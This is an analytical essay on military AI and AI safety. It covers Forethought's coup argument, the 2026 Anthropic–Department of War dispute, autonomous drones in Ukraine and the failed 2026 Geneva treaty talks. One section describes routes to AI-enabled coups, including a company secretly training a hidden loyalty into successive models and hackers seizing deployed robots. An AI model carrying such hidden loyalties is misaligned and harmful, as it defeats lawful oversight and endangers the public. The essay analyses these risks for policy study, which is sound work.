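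The main reply is that the two subjects overlap too much for people to choose between them. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes academics as concerned mainly with cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and rogue AGI, and as paying relatively little attention to what militaries had begun to deploy. Riley Simmons-Edler of Harvard Medical School and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the gap between civilian and military uses of AI is unusually small. Armies can adapt models and tools that civilian researchers built, often without those researchers knowing. Governments that see the military value of civilian work may restrict what scientists publish, where they travel and whom they work with.

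Simmons-Edler and colleagues would extend oversight to any system that needs machine learning to work, carries the risks specific to that technique, and helps to choose targets or apply force. Their definition includes software that only advises a commander, such as a language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve. Such a model is not an autonomous weapon, since a person still decides, but it can influence who is killed. Their examples of military command systems include Defense Llama, which Scale AI demonstrated in the United States, and ChatBIT, which the Chinese military demonstrated.

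The people who understand such models have had little say in the rules for using them in war. Defence officials led the early work on regulation, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, and AI researchers remain underrepresented at the UN and at the separate government summits on military AI. Their argument gives some frontier-model specialists a good reason to study military uses, but a weaker reason to join a treaty campaign, because a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover the advisory software.

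### Soldiers who can refuse

Weapons also returned to AI safety discussions through a worry about who would control them at home. Bogosian had pointed out that soldiers sometimes refuse to save a government and that obedient machines would not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, develops this point into a full argument.

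The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Anyone planning a coup must win over some of these people and hope the others stay out of the way. If drones and robots fully replace soldiers, and their builders make them loyal to one person, that person no longer needs the soldiers' consent. A small part of the armed forces might be enough, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units did not intervene. Afterwards the new ruler could replace strikers, disobedient officials and even the coup's own supporters with machines. Such a regime could last a very long time, which is why people who study existential risk take the argument seriously.

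A person or group could gain control of military robots in several ways. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists during a crisis that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which takes priority, so some carry out illegal orders. In another, the head of an AI company has its systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation passes it on until it reaches the military. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could also take over robots that an army had already deployed.

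Forethought's argument holds even if researchers solve alignment, because a perfectly obedient AI would help a usurper as readily as a lawful government. The scenario does require AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and armies willing to rely on it for a large share of their force. Militaries have strong reasons to test such machines carefully, but Forethought replies that competition could rush them and that even careful tests might miss a secret loyalty. No army has yet replaced its soldiers on anything like this scale, so the argument cannot be checked against a real case.

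80,000 Hours acted on the argument in June 2025, when it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of problems and said that work on them might be even more important than work on AI takeover. Its *Extreme power concentration* now rates the wider problem "highest priority", a grade above great power conflict, and includes an automated military coup among the routes to it. By its count, only a few dozen people work on the problem, but it advises most readers just to keep the risk in mind for now, because badly executed plans could backfire.

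The coup argument supports different rules from those the weapons campaign wanted. A president who personally directs ten thousand drones might exercise meaningful human control over every attack and still be able to overthrow the constitution. Preventing a coup depends on how many people have to agree before the weapons can be used, and whether any of them can refuse. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that AI systems follow the law, and that no single person direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. It does not propose a ban on autonomous weapons. Requiring a human operator for every attack would still help, because each operator can refuse, but much less so if a handful of loyal operators could approve thousands of attacks.

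### Anthropic and the Department of War

A contract dispute early in 2026 brought these concerns to a much larger public. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, the new name of the Department of Defense. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

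In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential.

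Amodei refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. AI can combine records of people's movements, browsing and associations, many of which the government can buy without a warrant, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more conditional. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models were not reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. Anthropic had offered to help the department make such weapons more reliable.

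The reliability objection weakens as models improve. Amodei's other objection, that without proper oversight these weapons cannot be trusted to exercise the judgment of professional troops, could still hold even if the engineering improves. It is also closer to the coup argument he had made in an interview, that constitutional protections depend partly on soldiers who would disobey illegal orders.

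President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it filed cases in two courts because Hegseth's department had issued two designations under different laws.

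The courts reached opposite results. In August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions, and the department had kept negotiating with the company it called a security risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. In Washington, a federal appeals court had already declined in April to suspend the other designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In November, Morse predicted in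 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

### A company's limit and a treaty

Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, responded on the day of the deadline. The institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) praised Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers at several AI companies for defending the principle that AI should never kill people without meaningful human control. Amodei had not gone that far, and thought that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons. Tegmark wanted these weapons prohibited in the United States and worldwide even if they worked well, because they could escalate conflicts and spread to terrorists and hostile states.

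Tegmark also argued that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and called on lawmakers to put the limits into law. The dispute supports his argument, because Anthropic's limit applied only to Claude and the company could have dropped it at any time. The limit also did not cover the simpler guidance software that can steer a small drone to its target without a frontier model. A treaty could cover every manufacturer in the states that joined, but it still had to be negotiated, while Anthropic's limit was already in force.

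Effective altruists disagreed about the refusal. In the EA Forum thread *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), one commenter wrote that liberal democracies should oppose mass surveillance in general, a broader position than Anthropic's objection to surveillance of Americans. Another singled out Amodei's passage on the possible need for fully autonomous weapons. A third, who also opposed mass surveillance everywhere, complained that critics often ignored the hard trade-offs Anthropic faced. A few comments cannot represent AI safety circles as a whole, but these commenters argued about Anthropic's conduct and said little about a treaty.

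Of the two approaches, the company's limit gained more visible support in 2026. FLI praised it, and a federal court ruled that the government could not punish Anthropic for defending it in public. In 2025, Forethought had similarly advised AI developers that their government contracts should include rules against helping with coups. Of these groups, only FLI also asked for a worldwide ban, so the dispute is better evidence of renewed concern about military AI than of new support for the treaty campaign. The ruling also left the Department of War free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Amodei that it had many and that none of them had ever raised such concerns.

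## What Ukraine, the UN talks and FLI's campaign show

When Aguirre and Bogosian argued in 2020 about swarms, escalation and treaties, they had little to rely on except forecasts and historical analogies. The war in Ukraine and six more years of diplomacy have since produced evidence on several of the points they disputed.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Most of the autonomy in use covers the last stretch of a flight. A pilot watches the drone's camera feed and chooses a target, software locks on to the target's image, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person chooses the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that Ukraine has put some of these systems into thousands of drones and that Russia has deployed the technology too. According to Trench Art, a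 military news site, it reached short-range explosive quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

Ukraine's long-range drones are more automated. According to the defence ministry, as reported by Euromaidan Press (2026), an operator flies the drone to an assigned map square, and onboard computers then take over navigation and targeting. The ministry's reasons are that jamming disrupts satellite navigation and dense air defences make predictable flight paths dangerous. Such a drone would count as an autonomous weapon if it picked among several possible targets inside the square, but not if planners had already specified the one it must find. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike.

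One Ukrainian drone pilot, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with moving vehicles. A developer quoted in the outlet's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that both sides were already capable of full autonomy but were not using it widely. The Washington think tank CSIS similarly concluded in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that the systems typically do not find, select and attack targets without people.

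The best-documented exception is a drone attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), about six small winged drones flew towards a petrol station. They carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator and sent no radio signals. Investigators believe Russian operators had programmed the drones to reach the station and left the final choice of target, such as a propane tank, to an onboard computer. One drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

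The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but some of it has outside support. Reporters photographed the computer modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed making them. Investigators could also read the unencrypted code that listed the targets the drones were trained to attack. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the evidence is stronger for this type of drone than for that particular one.

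One could also argue that the drone was still under human control, since a person chose the petrol station. A government could describe it as a more accurate cruise missile, and the 2015 letter exempted cruise missiles. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country is running its own tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently. No deaths have been reported from these tests. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not in large numbers.

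### How the forecasts and the doubts held up

The signers of the 2015 letter were right that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years. The war in Ukraine counts against Russell's view that automation is worthwhile only for swarms too large for human pilots, because jamming gives armies a reason to automate even a single drone. Jones (2020) had noted in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* that a fully autonomous weapon would need no communication link for an enemy to jam. Autonomy can therefore spread through an army that has no plans for mass killing.

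The cost of a swarm still looks higher than Aguirre estimated. The Nvidia module in the Russian drones sells for a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, modules for Aguirre's 200,000 drones would cost $60 million, three times what he allowed for the complete drones, excluding delivery. A simpler chip might be enough, and mass production would lower the price, but for now Bogosian's figure of hundreds or thousands of dollars for a capable drone is closer.

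Parts like these modules would also be hard to control. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but says that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each one. Russell's idea of having manufacturers report large orders might catch someone buying 200,000 modules, but would probably miss an army or armed group that bought a few dozen at a time.

Bogosian's doubts about attacks on cities have some support too. The Zaporizhzhia drones came in a group of about six, and a building stopped the one that killed people. This falls far short of a swarm that hunts tens of thousands of victims through a city. His hope that armies would build machines to choose targets carefully looks less well supported, because Russia tested these drones in a city before they could reliably steer around a wall.

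Aguirre wanted to begin by banning small anti-personnel drones. That ban might not have covered the weapon in the clearest case so far of an autonomous drone killing civilians, because the drone was targeting propane tanks rather than people. Covering it would take a broader rule on machines that select targets, the kind of rule that military powers resist most.

The effect of autonomous weapons on escalation remains untested. Russia and Ukraine were already at war when these weapons appeared, so their experience cannot show whether autonomy makes leaders more willing to start a war, or whether a clash between machines would draw two nuclear powers into a larger conflict. More relevant evidence may come soon, since McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible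 within the next few years.

### Majorities in New York

Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly because it votes by majority, so no single government can block a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. Resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect states' views and report back.

Austria, which had led work on the resolution, held a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024 for delegates from more than 140 countries. FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave a keynote speech on the mistakes AI makes in identifying objects, such as a system that mistook a referee's bald head for the football. That December the assembly called for consultations, which took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were open to every UN member, including the many that do not belong to the CCW, but had no mandate to negotiate.

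| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (resolution 78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views |
| December 2024 (resolution 79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York |
| November 2025 (committee vote) | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW's draft elements, with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on autonomous weapons |

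The October 2026 figures come from Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, which compares press coverage. Support stayed high as the requests grew more demanding, and the campaign kept its majority. But the United States, which has the largest military budget of any country, voted for resolution 78/241 and then joined Russia in voting against the 2025 text.

The CCW's expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements for a possible instrument, a deliberately vague word that covers anything from a treaty to a set of guidelines. It adopted a report in September. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed both countries. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, preferred to treat it as a minimum to build on. More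 than 70 states said they were ready to start negotiating a binding instrument in November.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every few years, and supporters hoped that the one opening on 16 November would finally launch treaty negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, describes a plan that 50 states backed on 22 October. Under the plan, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol, a new treaty attached to the CCW, by the end of the year.

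Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, speak. Delegates had to continue informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The conference chair proposed a two-year mandate for a binding protocol, while Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left open whether the result would be legally binding. France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict mandate, so their support had softened within a month.

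By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that China, Iran and Ukraine also expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. China's position shows that the major military powers did not all oppose a treaty, though a government risks little by being willing to discuss a protocol that others are certain to block.

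Løvold describes how the text was weakened. On Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, marking wording not yet agreed. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the protocol for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, they were offering to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", leaving open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected even to that, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

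Under the final decision, experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that states must "elaborate" by consensus. As Nakamitsu pointed out, it could still become a treaty, but any member can block that. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that a Brazilian diplomat explained the concessions by saying that countries such as Ireland, Austria and Brazil were afraid of leaving with nothing.

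The United States, Russia and Israel argued that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already covers these weapons. The US government would let each state set its own controls in line with that law. Jones had answered this argument in 2020 by citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, which held that existing law limits autonomy but does not settle how much human control an attack requires. Military interest probably mattered more than legal doctrine. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing the weapons, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month earlier.

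Diplomats accused Russia of stalling in bad faith but said the US delegates were looking for a consensus text. Even without Russia, the conference would have lacked consensus on a treaty. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also among those that resisted binding rules, and the American proposal ruled out a binding result from the start.

### FLI's weapons work since 2022

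FLI kept campaigning against autonomous weapons while its best-known appeals dealt with frontier models. It had released a sequel to *Slaughterbots* in late 2021, and in July 2023 it published *Artificial Escalation*, a short film about a war between the United States and China in which AI is involved in nuclear command. *Artificial Escalation* is closer to Ruhl's concern with nuclear stability than to the palm-sized killer drones of *Slaughterbots*. In June 2024, Tegmark responded publicly to the Pope's remarks to G7 leaders on autonomous weapons.

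The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had collected researchers' signatures in 2015, was organising events with governments by 2026. On 23 September that year it cosponsored a forum in New York during the General Assembly's week of speeches by national leaders. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists its partners as six governments (Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines), the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Austria's foreign minister and Nigeria's defence minister spoke.

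Anna Hehir, FLI's head of military AI governance, told the forum that states had already agreed on a draft text and should now start negotiating a treaty. She was still arguing for negotiations in Geneva on 20 November, when she said a minority of states were blocking progress. She had been too optimistic about the draft in September. States had agreed on it only after Russia and the United States had weakened it, and their agreement on a weak text did not mean they would accept a binding one.

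FLI's public output suggests that weapons are a continuing programme there but not its main one. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff, and the four recent projects it featured on its website in November 2026 included an index of AI companies' safety practices and a declaration on "pro-human" AI, but nothing specifically on weapons. In the eight weeks before the Geneva talks ended, it also issued statements on AI that improves itself and on the US midterm elections. Projects and statements are a crude measure of effort, because lobbying diplomats leaves few public traces.

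Within hours of the Geneva decision, Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement" and asked frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). In its 2020 position paper, FLI had already expected "incremental progress at best" from the CCW and thought a new protocol unlikely. Jones recommended stigmatising the weapons and looking for agreements in other forums, while keeping a binding ban as the goal.

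One defence of FLI's six further years on the CCW is that governments often need to see a forum fail before they will leave it, and the failure in November gives them a public reason to go. The talks may also have helped the campaign build its majority. But armies used the same years to develop and test the weapons, and Jones had warned that the chance to prevent the worst risks would probably pass once militaries had built the weapons into their strategies.

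### A treaty without the military powers

The failure in Geneva supports people who thought a ban was a poor investment. The campaign had researchers, a Secretary-General, two popes and most of the world's governments on its side, but could not get the word "negotiate" into the text. Ruhl's alternative, to start with the few states most likely to use the weapons, gained a little support that same week, when the United States said Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. They announced no agreement, but their two governments could restrain more of the world's military AI than the seven that had proposed treaty negotiations.

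Landmines are a more hopeful comparison. CCW members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate one separately, and 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The United States still used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades, which suggests that a treaty can influence countries that reject it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, says that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. Supporters could also ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

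The Ottawa Treaty is now also a cautionary example. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia, and the United States had agreed in late 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. Drones are central to the war in Ukraine, while mines were only a minor weapon for the major powers. Bogosian's worry that stigma would restrain some countries but not their rivals is therefore harder to dismiss than it was in 2020.

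It is also uncertain how many states would join a new treaty. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on negotiations, but only 50 backed the strict mandate for the CCW, and about a dozen supported a one-year deadline in Geneva. These numbers are not directly comparable because the General Assembly has more members than the CCW, but support falls as the commitment becomes more specific. A vote for a resolution also does not reliably show whether a government will give up a weapon.

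A treaty among willing states could still help by stopping its members from building or exporting small anti-personnel drones, which would make it harder for a minor state or armed group to buy a swarm. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia also showed that wreckage can reveal whether a drone had a link to an operator and what its makers had trained it to attack. This partly provides the verification that the 2015 letter lacked, though makers could defeat such an inspection by encrypting the software or adding an antenna.

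The failure in Geneva is a discouraging precedent for governing AGI. Jones wrote that if states cannot prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they would avoid a reckless race towards AGI. By that standard, FLI should now be more pessimistic about AGI, but the inference may be too strong. An autonomous weapon mainly endangers its targets, while an AGI that escapes control would endanger the country that built it. Rival governments would therefore have a selfish reason to reach an agreement on AGI, which they lack in the case of drones. Anyone who accepts this difference could also conclude that weapons talks are a poor guide to AGI and that effort should go directly into talks between the leading AI states.

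Success outside the CCW would instead show that governments can write rules for military AI quickly, and it would train diplomats who might later work on AGI. But this approach works by leaving out the countries that refuse, which would probably include some of those most likely to build AGI. A landmine treaty saves lives in every country that stops laying mines, even if others continue, whereas an AGI treaty could fail completely if it left out one leading developer. FLI said in its 2020 paper that a weapons ban should include "a critical mass" of the countries leading AI development, and it would be difficult for a treaty without the United States to meet that condition.
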